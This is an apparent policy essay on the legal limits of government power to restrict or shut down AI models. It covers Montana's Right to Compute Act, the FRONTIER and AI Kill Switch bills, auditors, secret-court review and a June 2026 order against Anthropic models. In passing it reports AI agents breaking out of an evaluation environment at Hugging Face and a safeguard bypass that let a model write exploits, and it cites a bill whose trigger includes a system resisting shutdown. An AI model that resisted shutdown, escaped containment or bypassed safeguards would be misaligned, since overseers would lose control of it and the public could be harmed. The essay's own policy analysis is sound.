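Montana became the first state to enact a "right to compute" in April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows officials to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

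American courts apply nearly the same test, known as strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict fundamental rights such as free speech. The government has to show that the law serves a vital aim and that no milder rule would achieve it. By contrast, courts normally uphold an economic regulation if legislators could have had some rational reason for it. A Montana town that required a permit to run large AI models at home would probably lose in court unless it could show a grave danger that only permits would prevent.

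The Act covers hardware, software, networks, encryption and anything else that helps to process information, even an analogue device such as a slide rule. It names four compelling interests:

- having operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure write a risk management policy
- stopping conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially children, from those who knowingly spread deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
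- preventing nuisances caused by data-centre buildings and equipment

Officials who rely on one of these interests don't have to argue that it is important enough, but they still have to show that their rule is necessary. The list is open-ended, so a court could add the prevention of cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The bill's original title also referred to "shutdown capabilities" for critical infrastructure controlled by AI. Legislators replaced this with the risk management policy, which an operator doesn't have to write until after deploying the system. The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised standard, such as NIST's. The duty applies to systems that make or strongly influence a "consequential decision", a term the Act doesn't define.

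### Weaknesses in the text

The Act's central clause is ambiguous in a way that could decide many cases. It describes a restriction on computing as one "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A judge might read this to mean that all such restrictions infringe those rights, in which case the strict test always applies. Or the judge might require a challenger to prove the infringement first, and then the Act would add little to the state constitution. The Act's statement of intent supports the first reading, because it applies the test to "any restrictions" on lawful computing.

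The word "lawful" also weakens the Act, because if the legislature made it a crime to run a certain model, the state could argue that running it was no longer a lawful purpose and that the Act didn't apply. The Act is an ordinary statute that the legislature can repeal or override, so it restrains agencies, counties and cities more than the legislature itself. It provides no damages for people whose rights officials violate, and no penalties for those officials.

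The Act expressly leaves federal law alone, and a state can't block a valid federal law. This is so even though the preamble is critical of "far-reaching restrictions" proposed by federal as well as state governments. Chip tracking, the rules on remote access and the June 2026 order against Anthropic would apply in Montana as elsewhere. The Act doesn't bind private companies either, so a cloud provider can still require customers to show a passport.

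### Home users or data centres?

Critics suspect that the AI industry supports right-to-compute laws to escape regulation and to defeat local opposition to data centres. Montana's law gives them some grounds. It covers "infrastructure" and doesn't limit its protection to individuals, so a company could use it to challenge a county's moratorium on new data centres. The county could rely on the nuisance exception if the problem was noise, but it would have more trouble if residents were worried about electricity prices, which the common law of nuisance doesn't usually cover.

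The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), written by a policy director at the pro-technology Abundance Institute, replies that fraud, harassment and other harmful conduct remain illegal and that the law forbids only "broad, preemptive bans on tools". This understates the law's scope, since the strict test also applies to any "condition, test, permit, or administrative practice" that restricts the normal use of computing. The essay also recommends the law to other states as a way to compete for computing projects, which supports the critics' view of who benefits.

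Both sides may be right, because the same wording protects both a teenager's gaming computer and a company's data centre. A law covering only equipment that people own for personal use would protect the teenager without weakening local planning rules.

Right-to-compute laws have spread more slowly than their supporters hoped. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a network of conservative state legislators and businesses, offers other states a model bill, the *Right to Compute Act*. Ohio legislators introduced a bill in 2025. In New Hampshire, a committee backed a bill 15–0 and the House passed it on 11 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *relative to the right to compute*, 2026). It then went to "interim study" and did not become law (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*). New Hampshire also considered a constitutional amendment, which, unlike Montana's Act, would bind later legislatures.

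### Exemptions, reviews and end dates

In 2024 Sastry, Heim and their colleagues proposed limits on compute controls, and these limits could also bind federal officials. Their proposal would exempt consumer hardware and other small-scale computing, and have regulators periodically revisit the list of controlled technology. Its procedural safeguards include public comment on draft rules, whistleblower protection, public reports and court review.

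Exempting consumer hardware keeps controls from restricting people's own computers. The June version of the Chip Security Act exempts it by covering only data-centre products. But the exemption doesn't protect people who use AI through a company's servers, such as Fable 5's users, who lost access to the model although nothing restricted their own computers.

Officials can use a periodic review to remove a control that no longer serves its purpose, but they can also use it to tighten the control. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, addresses this by letting officials raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but never lower it. They would have to review the figure every two years and publish their reasons. However, better algorithms could bring a dangerous model below the threshold, and officials would then need a new law to cover it. Passing one could be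 slow, but elected legislators would have to decide in public whether to extend the rules to smaller computers.

Expiry clauses are meant to stop emergency powers from becoming permanent, but their record is mixed. England's press licensing and Section 215 both lapsed, but only after repeated renewals. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the one declared over Iran in November 1979.

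The English and Section 215 powers ended because legislators had to vote to keep them and didn't. The president can extend the Iran emergency just by issuing a notice. An end date is therefore a stronger safeguard if renewal depends on someone other than the official who uses the power.

### Two bills for emergency shutdowns

On 23 July 2026, members of both parties introduced two bills that would give officials an explicit power to stop an AI model. They are the FRONTIER Act, announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

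| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director |
| What the order can cover | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Systems that cost over $100 million in compute, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them |
| Trigger | An imminent risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened, such as a system resisting shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or causes $100 million in damage |
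| Duration | 45 days at first, then 90 days, renewable without limit | No end date |
| Appeal to the department | A hearing, with a ruling within 30 days | A petition within 48 hours, with a ruling within five days |
| Appeal to a court | Only after a final order, except for some constitutional claims | A petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
| Disclosure | Final orders published with redactions, and every order sent to Congress within three days | A report to Congress, and notice to users where practicable |

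The FRONTIER Act would require each order to describe the danger, state what would end the restriction and set out any correction that would solve the problem. The Secretary would also have to lift any part of an order that wasn't needed to prevent the risk. At the hearing, the department would have to show the company the information it relied on and prove that the evidence was adequate.

The main weakness is in the first 45 days. During that time the Secretary can act on a "preliminary determination", and can skip advance notice by finding that there is no time for it. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer. A company cannot bring an ordinary court challenge until the Secretary issues a final order, so a Secretary could suspend its model for several weeks, let the order lapse and never have to defend it before a judge. This falls short of the *Freedman* tests, which require a prompt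 court decision.

A delay of several weeks can be very expensive. Ball points out in his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up.

The bill does let courts hear claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. Read literally, this exception would not cover a claim that the Secretary had used a valid power to punish a critic, which is close to the argument Anthropic won in California against the Pentagon. Judges might allow such a claim anyway, because they are reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred courts from hearing constitutional claims.

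Another clause bars anyone in the federal government, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except under the Act. This would stop officials from choosing an older law with fewer safeguards, but they could avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as foreign espionage or the reliability of a military supplier.

An exclusivity clause has failed before. In 1978 Congress made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the criminal wiretap laws the exclusive means of electronic surveillance inside the United States. President Bush bypassed them in 2001, and a newspaper revealed this four years later. By contrast, a company whose model stopped working would know at once that something had happened, and the FRONTIER Act would let it sue.

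### Who could lose access under the kill switch bill

The AI Kill Switch Act has a clearer route to court, but its trigger is too narrow and too vague. Officials could use the power only after an incident, so they could not use it to prevent a first attack. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI might argue that this exempts its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation. Officials could reply that the agents had left the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires.

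The bill's definition of "loss of control" covers a system that pursues an unintended goal by disobeying its developer or operator in any "high-stakes context". Models fail to follow instructions fairly often, and the bill doesn't specify which contexts count.

The most worrying provision for ordinary users would require companies to be able to suspend any user whom they or the Secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. After a qualifying incident, the Secretary could order such suspensions as part of a "proportionate" response. The company could appeal, but the bill gives the suspended user no way to do so. A user can break terms of service without doing anything illegal, and companies write those terms broadly. Limiting the power to accounts connected with the incident would remove most of this danger.

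Both bills were still proposals in late 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee vote in September and new language in response to the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Lieu, who was about to chair the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass shutdown powers before new members took their seats in January (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). In the Senate, Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

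### Private auditors

Ball prefers supervising companies to approving each model. A company releases many models, he argues, and future ones may change daily or differ for every user. He would base a federal law on the laws in California, New York and Illinois that make large developers publish their safety plans. Government-certified private auditors would then check whether companies follow those plans, including when they use models internally to do AI research.

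This would make it harder for officials to invent a standard for one company, because everyone could read the plans and several auditors could apply them. Ball also hopes foreign governments would trust a private auditor more than an American agency. The FRONTIER Act adopts much of the scheme and would require a licensed auditor to assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

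Ball concedes that auditors would at first check companies against rules the companies wrote themselves. He thinks this is unavoidable because nobody yet knows what a good standard looks like. He now works at OpenAI, which would be one of the audited companies.

Officials who wanted to harm a developer could also put political pressure on it by threatening its auditor's licence, without giving the developer an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would lose their licences if models they had verified failed to keep risks at an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as one where the benefits outweigh the risks. The bill requires published regulations on revoking licences, which would help, but weighing benefits against risks still leaves much room for judgement.

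### Disclosure, Congress and government sanctions

The Center for American Progress wants any temporary restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override the decision. These conditions would apply to both open-weight and closed models, "regardless of the authority used". That wording would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act, because officials could not avoid the safeguards by citing export law.

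An override by Congress is a limited check on executive power because the president can veto it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote alone. It has to pass a measure and send it to the president, and overturning a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell well short of two-thirds.

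Congress could avoid this by writing the law so that a restriction ends after, say, 30 days unless Congress approves an extension. The president would then need votes to continue the restriction, and opponents would no longer need votes to stop it. However, a slow or divided Congress might let a justified restriction lapse.

In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers constitutionally protected expression. His best evidence is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act would have prevented it, because the Pentagon relied on procurement law and did not claim that Claude was about to cause a catastrophe. A limit on sanctions would therefore have to cover government contracts as well.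 It could, for instance, bar officials from penalising a supplier's unrelated business because the supplier refused a contract term.

### What the surveillance court's record shows

Evidence about an AI model's hacking skills may be too sensitive to discuss in open court. Judges could examine it in secret, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has done in surveillance cases since the late 1970s. The Chief Justice chooses that court's 11 judges. They normally hear only from the government, and the people under surveillance don't know that there is a case.

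From 1979 to 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused 11 of more than 33,900 applications, or about one in 3,000, according to figures the Justice Department reported to Congress. Critics called the court a rubber stamp.

Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, replied in 2013 that the figures counted only final applications and left out cases in which the government had changed or withdrawn a request after the court objected. He wrote that 24.4% of applications over three months that year changed substantively because of the court's questions or decisions.

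The federal courts' administrative office has since published fuller numbers, which also count requests that the government dropped once it learned they would fail. For 2017 they were:

| Result | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 1,147 | 71% |
| Modified | 391 | 24% |
| Refused in part | 50 | 3% |
| Refused completely | 26 | 2% |
| Total | 1,614 | 100% |

These numbers support Walton's claim that the judges did more than approve applications as submitted. They don't show that the judges were strict enough, because a modification can be as small as an added reporting requirement. A low refusal rate doesn't prove that they were too lenient either. Ordinary judges also refuse very few applications for criminal wiretaps, partly because prosecutors avoid submitting weak ones.

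Checks on the applications themselves are more informative. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four. The inspector general then looked at 29 other applications. The FBI could not find a file of supporting documents for four of them, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or claims without adequate support. The department later said that very few of these errors were material. Even so, the judges had no good way to discover the errors, because nobody taking part in the proceedings had a reason to challenge the government's facts.

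The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the bulk collection of telephone records, accepting a sweeping legal argument without hearing the other side. Congress responded in 2015 by creating a panel of outside lawyers to advise the judges on new and important legal questions. These lawyers don't represent the person under surveillance, and the court decides most applications without them.

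Secret review of an AI restriction could work better, because the company would know about the order and could send lawyers with security clearances to contest the evidence. Its engineers could repeat the government's test and report whether a weaker model gave the same result. But the company might settle with the government to get its product back, leaving nobody to argue for the users. The court would need to hear from an independent advocate for the users and publish as much of its reasoning as possible.

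### The June 2026 order as a test

The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. If officials had used the FRONTIER Act instead, the deadlines would have fallen as follows, assuming that Anthropic challenged the order the next day:

- **12 June:** Anthropic receives a written order with the preliminary reasons and the conditions for lifting it.
- **15 June:** Committees in Congress must have a copy.
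- **27 June:** The Secretary must answer Anthropic's request to lift the order.
- **13 July:** The Secretary must rule after a hearing.
- **20 July:** The order lapses, if the ruling came on 13 July and no final order has replaced it.

The real order ended nearly two weeks before the Secretary's deadline to rule, so probably before any court could have considered an ordinary challenge. The Act would also have allowed the same ban on foreign nationals, because an order may restrict "categories of persons". But Anthropic would have been better informed. It got only verbal evidence in June, whereas under the Act officials would have had to tell it in writing what they feared and what would satisfy them.

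The Act's trigger, an imminent catastrophic risk, might have made a bigger difference. The Act excludes a model's help with a cyber weapon if that help is already publicly available. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could produce the same exploit, officials would have struggled to show such a risk. They might then have used export law instead, as they did in June, and cited foreign military intelligence as the reason.

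In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado (2026) argues that the government should have handled the bypass like an ordinary software flaw, by describing it to the company in confidence and setting a deadline for a fix. If the fix failed, officials could restrict the particular behaviour, such as writing exploits, before considering a complete shutdown. She would also require officials to show that open-weight and foreign models didn't already have the same ability.

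This would probably have spared users the most disruption, because Anthropic produced a fix within three weeks. It would have been riskier if the bypass had removed all the safeguards, since attackers could have used the bypass while the company worked on a fix. Maldonado allows faster action when there is a credible risk of catastrophe.

Her proposal to write the June executive order into law is less convincing. She wants rules that a later administration can't easily reverse, but the order relies on a classified benchmark and never defines a trusted partner. Unless Congress fixed both problems first, putting the order into law would make them harder to correct.

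| Safeguard | Likely effect on the June order |
|---|---|
| A right to compute like Montana's | None, because the order was federal |
| An exemption for consumer hardware | None, because the models ran on Anthropic's servers |
| Licensed private auditors | Officials could have got a quick independent opinion on the bypass, but could still have sent the letter |
| FRONTIER Act | Written reasons and notice to Congress, but no ordinary court review within the 18 days |
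| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably no power to act, because no qualifying incident had happened, though export law would still have been available |
| Disclosure and court access under any law | A published order, and a judge who could have suspended it |
| Approval by Congress after 30 days | None, because the order ended sooner |
| Secret court review before the order | Officials would have had to present evidence to a judge, who might have rejected a worldwide ban |
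| Notice and time to fix the flaw | Perhaps no shutdown at all |

A judge could have heard an urgent request within a day or two, as American courts already do for temporary restraining orders. Officials could have suspended the models on Friday evening and defended the decision in court on Monday, with Anthropic's engineers there to answer them.

The two bills would give the right to a hearing or an appeal to the developer. British lawmakers cited by Maldonado say hospitals, companies and researchers were using Anthropic's Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Neither bill would give a right to challenge a shutdown to customers such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order.
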